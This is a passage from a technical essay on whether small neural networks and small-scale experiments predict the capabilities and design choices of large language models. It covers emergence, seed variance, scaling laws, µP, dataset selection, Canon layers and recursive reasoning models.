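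|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, but accuracy barely increases at first and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that is right 0.2% of the time has about an 80% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether capabilities appear only at scale by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored each answer by the number of changes needed to correct it, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one giving credit only for an exact match and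 the other only for ranking the right option first. Small networks that compress and rebuild images also improved smoothly with size, but the researchers made the ability seem to appear suddenly by counting only images with an error below a cutoff.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that large models can't have emergent abilities. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Smooth improvement under partial credit suggests that small models have the ability in a partial form, which is encouraging for people who study them. But a small model that earns partial credit may not use the same mechanism as a large one. It could get the first digit right by rough estimation and the last by a separate rule, without having any method for the digits in between.

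### Training the same network 200 times

Both sides of the dispute usually looked at one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add, using 200 random seeds at each size. The training sums had numbers of up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40-digit numbers, so a network could pass only if it had learned a method that works on longer numbers than it had seen. To make this feasible, they had the networks write each answer from the last digit to the first and added markers to show which digits belong together. They varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers, keeping eight attention heads per layer, and separately varied the width from 1 to 12 heads per layer, keeping six layers.

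At many sizes, networks that differed only in their random seed fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did badly. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped, but the share of runs that got at least 20% of the long sums right increased gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs.

Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing network sizes, and that a successful run scores 80% while a failed one scores 0. The average score rises steadily, from 8% to 24%, 40%, 56% and 72%. But the most common score is 0 at the two smallest sizes and 80% at the two largest. Someone who trains only one network per size will probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

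Highly successful runs appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two heads per layer, sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. In a second task, counting from one number to another, single-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but always failed at longer ones, no matter how wide the networks were.

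Averages can also be misleading in the counting task. As four-layer networks became wider, their average accuracy fell and then recovered, even though the successful runs kept improving. The average fell only because fewer networks succeeded.

To test whether harsh scoring had created the clusters, the researchers replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The clusters remained, even though this loss changes smoothly with the model's probabilities and so can't produce a jump by itself.

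In one grammar task, networks had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front, while a simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Most networks with six layers learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. Networks with three layers scored around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently.

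### Clusters in a pretrained model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset only parts of existing models. They set the last attention layer and the output matrix of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 reinitialisations for each mixture, although an appendix gives only 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

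When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most of the smaller models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With a larger share of MMLU, all 80 models scored about 25% or better. The larger model did so in every run with only 10% MMLU.

The two clusters at 10% were also visible in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5%, almost every model scored zero, so clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The distribution of loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak, so the clusters were specific to the exam questions.

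These results show that both sides were partly right. Wei and colleagues were right that some abilities are close to all-or-nothing in a given model, and a smoother score doesn't always remove the jump. But the size at which one run first succeeds can be far above the size at which success becomes possible. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that something changes gradually, but in these experiments it was mostly the probability of success rather than the ability of each model.

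The evidence from Qwen is much weaker than the evidence from addition. Resetting one layer and the output matrix leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so all 80 runs began with nearly the same knowledge of language and the exam subjects, and the experiment can't show how much complete training runs would differ in what they learn. It mainly tests whether a damaged model relearns an answer format, and even the better cluster started at the level of random guessing. Both models are also small by current standards.

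The addition result is encouraging for research on minimal systems. If only 10% of runs succeed at some small size, a researcher who trains 20 networks of that size has an 88% chance of getting at least one that works, and can then analyze how it does the task. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that small networks can't do a task.

### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If individual skills appear suddenly, it may seem odd that a model's total loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain both facts at once. They suggest that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, and make three assumptions:

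- A model has either learned a given skill or not.
- Models learn the most useful skills first.
- If k is a skill's rank, from the most to the least often needed, the skill's frequency is proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number.

If each missing skill costs the same amount whenever the text calls for it, a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

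remaining loss ∝ (n+1)^−(1+a) + (n+2)^−(1+a) + … ≈ n^−a / a

This is a power law, like the measured scaling laws. If a = 0.5, a model with four times as many skills has half as much remaining loss, because 4^−0.5 = 0.5. Each jump is too small to show up in the total loss. The 400th skill, for example, is needed only 1/8,000 as often as the first.

In the model, if every skill takes up the same number of parameters, halving the remaining loss requires a network four times as large. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, halving the loss requires eight times as much data, because a skill with four times the rank is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer.

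Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 odd-or-even tasks like those Nam and colleagues used, with task frequencies that followed a power law (a = 0.4). Networks with one hidden layer learned each task rather suddenly once they had enough parameters or data, while their total loss fell smoothly as a power law.

Language models gave less clear results. For the six smallest Pythia models tested, the measured exponent was 0.083, which would mean halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. Loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens but at several sizes on most, which the researchers attribute to tokens that depend on more than one skill. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by how training on each one would change the model's parameters. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The groups'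 sizes fell with rank at an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, but the difference is within the measurement's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

Later theories keep only part of this picture. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a model of the data to derive a power law for subtask frequencies, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of adding parameters well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

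Michaud and colleagues noted that researchers would need several seeds at each size to tell real jumps from noise. Zhao and colleagues have since done this for a few tasks, and the clusters they found support the idea that a model either has certain skills or lacks them. But runs at the same size can end up with different skills, so networks don't always learn skills in the same order. Even in the experiment with 500 tasks, the starting weights may have influenced which tasks a network learned.

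If the quantization model is roughly right, a rare skill may appear only in large models because thousands of more common skills come first, not because the skill needs a large network. With a = 0.5, the 10,000th skill is needed a millionth as often as the first. A small network might learn that skill from a corpus in which it was common.

### Small models on simple text

Eldan and Li (2023) tried something similar with fluent English in *TinyStories*. Models with around 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2-small, could rarely write more than a few coherent words. This might have been because English is too complex for small networks, or because training on web text also makes them learn facts about many other subjects. To find out, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories for small children. Each story had to include three words chosen at random from a list of about 1,500,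 because the stories were otherwise very similar.

Eldan and Li found that models with fewer than 10 million parameters, and even some with a single layer, could learn to write consistent stories several paragraphs long in almost perfect grammar. They gave several models a prompt in which Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is told no, "so instead she asked". A model with 33 million parameters and four layers continued with "her dad for a cat". A model with 2.5 million parameters wrote that Lily asked her mother for a dog again. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote that she asked her father and that the family then brought home a Chihuahua.

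The comparison with GPT-2 XL is a little unfair because that model had trained on very different text. GPT-4 also graded the stories, and Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI suggested in Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* that it might favour models it had helped to train. This matters less when the small models are compared with each other. All of them learned grammar before consistency. Wide networks with few layers seemed better at recalling facts, and deeper, narrower ones at following the plot.

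*TinyStories* shows that a model doesn't need hundreds of millions of parameters to write coherently if the world it describes is small enough. The paper is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the stories require only very simple kinds.

### A model that stopped at fifth grade

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) restricted the data in a similar way but trained much larger models and used better controls. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens of material from the American elementary-school curriculum, which ends with fifth grade, at about age 11. They then trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters from scratch, along with a control for each that had the same design and the same amount of training, but on unfiltered text. The project is therefore in effect a very large retraining ablation.

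The filter was so strict that, in a test on passages with known grade levels, it kept only about 35% of the elementary ones and none of the harder ones. On a second collection, it let through 2.5% of 6,000 passages for older students, and only three of the passages it let through clearly contained advanced concepts. The resulting 5-billion-parameter model's explanation of gravity is "the force that pulls everything down", and its explanation of Schrödinger's cat is "a cat with two faces".

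Larger filtered models did much better on maths problems from the school grades in their curriculum. The smallest one beat its control on these problems, perhaps because no advanced material was competing for its capacity, but this advantage disappeared at larger sizes. Size helped somewhat on problems from grades 6 and 7, many of which still resemble elementary arithmetic. On grade 8 problems, the filtered model stayed near zero at all three sizes.

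More attempts didn't close the gap either. After 1,024 tries at each grade 8 problem, the 5-billion-parameter model had solved less than half as many problems as its control according to the main text, or about two-thirds as many according to an appendix.

Li and colleagues then tried post-training, first on written solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Both the filtered model and its control improved within the curriculum, but beyond it the filtered model improved only modestly, and considerably less than the control. It made no difference whether the reinforcement learning used elementary problems or problems from all grades. One likely reason is that the researchers repeatedly limited training to problems the current model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model couldn't learn from problems it never solved.

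Finally, they put three worked examples of each kind of problem in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Correct within the curriculum | Correct beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions explained in sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The model copied the style of the examples, so when they were short, it wrote less and made more mistakes. Explanations of the method had no effect.

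These results are good evidence that missing data, not model size, set the limit in this range, but they don't rule out that greater scale could make up for it. The largest model is only about eight times the size of the smallest, while many of the jumps Wei and colleagues collected occurred between roughly 10 and 500 billion parameters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from examples in the prompt may be much weaker at 5 billion parameters than in leading models. The reinforcement learning was also limited, and a longer programme that introduced harder material in steps might have worked.

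School grade levels are also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. The filtered model was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, though children learn to divide by single-digit numbers first.

Missing data seems to matter less when the corpus contains related examples, as it did for phrases like "a beautiful five days". The partial gains in grades 6 and 7 fit this, because the curriculum still contained closely related arithmetic. A larger model may be better at using related examples, but it seems to need some to learn from.

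### What needs size and what needs data

Depth is the aspect of size that capabilities most clearly require. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule can't remove a limit like this. The one-layer counting networks had the same kind of problem. But these tasks need only a few layers, which a minimal system can easily have. A model that writes out intermediate steps can also spread a long computation over many passes through the network.

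Broad knowledge probably also requires size, since a network has to store facts in its parameters. A small model can still learn any narrow part of that knowledge, so researchers can use one to study how recall works, but they need a large model to study how a network fits millions of facts into limited space.

Several other abilities that looked like products of scale in 2022 depended heavily on training. Wei and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions helped only at about 68 billion parameters, but noted that other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers to maths word problems only at a similar size. Yet models with 40 million parameters did better at eight-digit addition when fine-tuned to write out their working. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison,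 but it suggests that small models may often lack training rather than capacity.

MMLU is an even clearer example. In 2022, models seemed to need at least 70 billion parameters to beat guessing on average, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did so in its original form, before Zhao and colleagues reset its last layer. Some of that progress may come from training text that resembles the test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training raises scores and can distort claims about emergence.

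The abilities that matter most in current models are largely untested in small ones. Nobody has built a minimal system that completes a freelance project lasting many hours, or that recognises an unfamiliar safety test and changes its behaviour. These abilities may require a large model because they combine many skills. If a task needs 20 independent skills and a model has each with probability 0.9, it has all 20 about 12% of the time. Raising each probability to 0.99 increases that to about 82%.

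Researchers could test whether one of these abilities needs scale by designing a corpus that makes its component skills common, as *TinyStories* did for fluent writing. They would need to train small models with many seeds at each size, and a larger model on the same corpus. If the larger model succeeded reliably and every smaller one failed, that would be good evidence that the ability needs scale. If some of the small models succeeded, researchers could study the ability in detail in those models.

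## Whether experiments on small models predict large ones

Companies that build large models also depend on small experiments, because they can't afford to try every idea at full size. If a developer increases training text in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one model with a billion parameters therefore takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million parameters, or about 65,000 with 4 million. They also note that experiments now make up most of the cost of developing a model, rather than final training runs.

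Many of these experiments are retraining ablations, in which developers compare small models trained with and without a new component or dataset. This works only if the better choice for a small model is also better for a large one.

### Why rankings can reverse

A careful developer tests each design at several sizes and fits a curve to the results:

predicted loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, the floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, A describes the size of the loss above the floor, and α describes how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. The developer then compares the curves at the compute budget planned for the large model. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some of the small runs out of the fit and checking that the curve predicts them.

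A design can have a worse A but a better α. Suppose two designs have the same floor, and their remaining loss is 0.50 × C^(−0.10) for the first and 0.55 × C^(−0.12) for the second, with C measured in multiples of the smallest run:

| Compute | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 10,000 | 0.199 | 0.182 |

Someone who tested only the smallest size would choose the first design, which is worse for the large model.

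Real designs do differ in this way. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a model that gains parameters during training. At 10²⁰ operations, which is within the range the researchers measured, an ordinary model would need 1.6 times as much compute to match it. The fitted curves project that this figure would rise to 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. That budget is far beyond the measured range, though the researchers also trained one model at eight times the largest budget used to fit the curves, and its result fell on the predicted curve.

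Other settings usually change along with size, and they can also reverse a ranking. For example, large runs tend to use larger batches, which means they process more text per update. In one set of experiments in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), an optimiser called KL-SOAP-H had the lowest loss at a batch size of 128K, but ShampooH had the lowest at 2M. A laboratory that compared them only on small batches would probably choose the wrong one for its large run.

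### Small models are harder to tune

Many researchers had concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are too erratic for scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. They trained models with between 4 and 34 million parameters, using random combinations of hyperparameters, and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

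Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Poorly chosen settings will often make the small model look worse than it is and exaggerate the benefit of size. They can also make a good design look bad if it needs different settings.

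Developers can afford to tune hundreds of small models, but no one can do the same for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so developers need a way to carry good settings over from small models.

### Reusing a learning rate

The best-known method is maximal update parametrization, or µP. Normally the best learning rate depends on a network's width. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), it shifted by roughly a factor of ten when the width grew from 256 to 8,192, and the smallest network's best rate gave very bad results in the largest. Under µP, the best rate stays about the same, provided that developers scale it separately for each kind of weight. For a network m times as wide, trained with the common optimiser Adam, the main rule is

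learning rate for hidden layers = base learning rate / m

The output weights get the same reduction and also start smaller, while the input weights keep the base learning rate.

A single neuron that adds up 256 inputs, each about 1 in size, shows the reason for the rule. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, say 0.001, in whichever direction reduces the error. On the example that caused the update, these changes all push the neuron's output the same way, so together they move it by 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. With 4,096 inputs, they would move it by about 4.1, which could easily wreck what the network has learned. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.26.

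The random starting weights don't have this problem because their signs are mixed, so they partly cancel out. Their sum grows only with the square root of the width, and the usual starting values already allow for that. Lowering the learning rate of the whole network wouldn't work, because the input weights would hardly learn. The effect of their updates doesn't grow with width.

*Tensor Programs V* tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters, a sixteenth as wide, and copied its settings. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the rerun mistakenly used a different kind of attention and stored its numbers less precisely. In a smaller but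 cleaner experiment on translation, using µP to copy settings from a model a quarter as wide worked slightly better than tuning the full model directly for the same compute. Training failed completely when the settings were copied without µP.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges to a constant as networks get wider. Simon and colleagues count such results as evidence for a general theory of training, but μP may work in practice for a different reason.

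*Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured updates in language models and found that they line up with the inputs as µP assumes, but only briefly at the start of training. After that, narrow and wide networks respond about equally to an update of the same relative size, so dividing the learning rate by the width ratio m makes the wide network learn too slowly.

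Weight decay corrects this. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. The weights eventually reach a size at which decay and growth balance, and each update, as a fraction of the weights, is then proportional to

√(ηλ)

Engineers had already found that µP works best when the weight decay λ is multiplied by m whenever the learning rate η is divided by m. This keeps the product ηλ the same, so the relative updates end up equal at every width and µP's reduction of the learning rate no longer has any effect. With standard weight decay, the learning rate transferred poorly. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mostly gives wide networks a gentler start, and they could largely replace it with a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually.

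For several years, developers could use small networks to find a good learning rate for large ones while probably being wrong about why this worked. The error matters when another part of the training setup changes, because a developer who trusted the original explanation would have had no reason to expect that switching to another version of weight decay would break the method.

### Forecasting a run 300 times larger

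Predicting a large model's loss is harder than choosing its learning rate. Marin, an open research project, recently predicted the loss of the largest model in its Delphi series, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models in the series and publicly registered its forecast. According to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took one three-hundredth of the compute of the run it predicted.

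This result is convincing because the team registered the forecast in advance and couldn't adjust the formula afterwards. It is also a much better result than most. Madsen and colleagues predicted the loss of Steerling-8B to within 0.11, but an error of that size could hide an important difference between two designs, since it is more than twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the usual formula, with separate terms for size and data, predicted a model of 1.7 billion parameters poorly. A formula that let the two interact did better.

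Small errors in the fitted law matter more the further a developer extrapolates. If the estimate of α is off by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor is off by about 6% after a 300-fold extrapolation and by about 12% after a 100,000-fold one. Errors in the floor are an even bigger problem. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of small runs and got curves that agreed well near the data but had very different floors. At a large enough scale, the predicted difference between two designs depends mainly on these badly estimated floors.

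They ran into this when they compared putting a transformer's normalization layers before each block or after it. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before", which also did better in their small models. But when they extrapolated, "after" eventually won if each design had its own floor, though not if the two shared one. They chose "before" because it did better near the data and was easier to tune. That was sensible, but they already knew the accepted answer, so their choice is weaker evidence than Delphi's forecast.

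Delphi's problem was also easier in one respect, because its small and large models used the same recipe and data mixture and the team had to predict only the effect of more compute. The forecast does not show which parts of the recipe were responsible for the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a fitted power law summarises a regime without identifying the mechanism. To find out whether one part of the recipe mattered, the team would have to train models without it, preferably at more than one size.

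### Choosing a dataset with small runs

Developers often need to know only which of two options is better, not what loss either will reach. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small runs correctly identify the better of two training datasets. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, though they stopped most of the repeat runs early to save compute. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size also produced the 1-billion-parameter model with the better average score on ten benchmarks.

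Comparing two datasets by training 150-million-parameter models on each correctly predicted which would produce the better full-sized model about 80% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Each small model takes about 2% of the compute of a full-sized one. Some of the wrong predictions probably mattered little because the two datasets were so similar. At the largest size, the standard deviation of scores was as high as 2 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

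Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several sizes, and none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that two curves will cross. They often saw curves cross, although the crossings were hard to distinguish from noise. One possible explanation is that the fitted curves added more error than they removed. The researchers also set learning rates with a general formula instead of tuning them for each run, which may have hurt the smallest models most.

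The scoring method for the small models made a large difference. All-or-nothing accuracy hides partial ability on difficult benchmarks, so the researchers also used the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. With this measure, five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, became over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute. It didn't help with two maths benchmarks, where the small runs remained almost useless for predicting accuracy.

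The 80% figure applies to models with up to a billion parameters, and a dataset's benefit may not last in larger ones. For example, removing low-quality web pages, as described earlier, helped only at low compute budgets. A retraining ablation at such a budget would correctly show that the removal helps small models, but it would be a poor guide for someone building a large one.

### Tasks that isolate one skill

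Ordinary text mixes many skills, so a small model trained on it may show no difference between two designs even if one is much better at reasoning. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried to solve this with five invented tasks, each meant to test one skill:

- Depo tests how many steps a model can follow. Given a shuffled list of links such as A→C and C→B, it has to find where it arrives after k steps from a given start.
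- Brevo tests whether it can follow many branches at once, by listing everything that one item depends on.
- Capo measures how many facts about invented people it can store per parameter.
- Mano tests calculation with memorised facts. For example, the model has to give the remainder when (4 × 7) + (9 − 3) is divided by 23, which is 11.
- Lano tests whether it can learn a language with nested structure.

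The model can't write out intermediate steps, so it has to compute the answer internally. The researcher can generate unlimited data and make sure it includes problems of every difficulty.

These experiments led to the Canon layer, a very small addition to a network. It spares the model from using attention when a token just needs to know what came immediately before it. A Canon layer adds a weighted mix of the current position and the three before it:

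new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

where hₜ is the activity at position t and training sets the weights, separately for each number in the list. This increases a transformer's parameters by less than 0.2%. In the invented tasks, it let models reason through two to four times as many steps.

At first the benefit mostly disappeared in ordinary training. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, a common scale for university research, and most differences between designs could not be distinguished from noise. Changing only the random seed could move a benchmark score by 2–4 points.

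Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter runs cost roughly $100,000 each. In all four settings tested, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. The best scores improved as follows:

| | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 62.3 to 63.8 | 53.2 to 56.1 |
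| 8 billion parameters | 66.9 to 67.7 | 60.6 to 62.4 |

This is a success for small experiments, because tasks run on models with under 100 million parameters predicted something that ordinary training at 1.3 billion had not shown. The gain in points was smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion, though that doesn't show that it will disappear. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score, and Allen-Zhu saw no sign that this reduction shrinks as models grow. Two open models with over 500 billion parameters now use similar layers, but we can't tell from their developers' choice how much the layers help at that size.

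The large runs don't completely isolate the effect of the Canon layer, because the new models also applied their usual method of encoding word order to only a quarter of the numbers in each attention head. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of these changes, and the earlier small experiments are the main reason to credit the layer.

A second prediction, about networks that replace attention with a fixed-size memory, gives more evidence about causes. Newer versions of these networks use increasingly elaborate rules to update the memory. In the small tasks, a simple version with Canon layers did about as well as the elaborate ones. At up to 8 billion parameters, the simple design with Canon layers also came within 0.3 points of a more complex one that had beaten it at every size without them. The complex update rule may therefore help mainly by mixing information from neighbouring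 tokens, which can be done directly with much less computation.

Allen-Zhu suggests that small invented tasks can be a better guide to architecture than large runs on real text. The main evidence is that none of the 64 models reliably did better than guessing on a very simple question. A model reads that Ann was born in 1987, that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and similar facts about two other pairs, then has to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. However, when the text contained nothing else, the largest transformers were right about half the time, compared with one in three for guessing. Small models trained on suitable examples can follow many more steps than this question requires.

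This is a good argument against judging a design's reasoning by standard benchmarks alone, but a less convincing reason to trust the invented tasks over real training. If large models rarely use a skill in practice, or write out the steps when they do, a design that is better at the skill without writing out the steps may bring little benefit. The only way to find out is to run the larger experiment, as Allen-Zhu did for the Canon layer.

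### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Even when a small system performs well, its designers can credit the wrong part. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They reported a score of about 40%, higher than the scores of some far larger language models at the time.

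They attributed this to a brain-inspired design with two connected modules. One updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while the other updates quickly and handles details.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on puzzles that its designers hadn't seen. It scored 32%, which was still impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then ran a series of ablations on the public puzzles:

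| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of similar size replaces the two modules | Within about 5 points of the original |
| The model gets one chance to revise its answer, instead of none | About 13 points better |
| Training uses only examples from the test puzzles, with no other puzzles | 31%, down from 41% |
| Training uses 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | About the same |

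The hierarchy therefore contributed little. The ordinary transformer wasn't tuned, and tuning might have closed the remaining gap. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for it to improve, which the original paper had discussed much less. The third result also changes what the score means. The model trained on the few solved examples that come with each test puzzle, and most of its ability came from learning these particular puzzles, with only limited help from what it had learned on others.

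In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung took the simplification further with the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network that repeatedly revises its answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It solved 87% of very hard sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% for the earlier model. Ablations of the new model led to the same conclusions about what matters as the foundation's ablations. Using separate networks for the two roles lowered the sudoku score to 82%, while training on only the last step of each round of revision, as the earlier model did, lowered it to 57%.

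Another of these ablations gave a correct result that could easily mislead someone building a larger system. Doubling the number of layers, with fewer repetitions to compensate, lowered the sudoku score from 87% to 80%. This is probably because the network learned from only about 1,000 puzzles and altered versions of them, so a bigger network memorised them more easily. The result doesn't show that a language model trained on trillions of tokens would be better with fewer layers.

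Much larger models have since overtaken both systems on these benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 two months later. These models trained on enormous amounts of other material and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They may revise their answers much as the small models' outer loop does, but ablations of the small models can't show whether they do. To test whether the loop still helps a model that can already reason in text, researchers would have to train one such model with the loop and a matching one without it.
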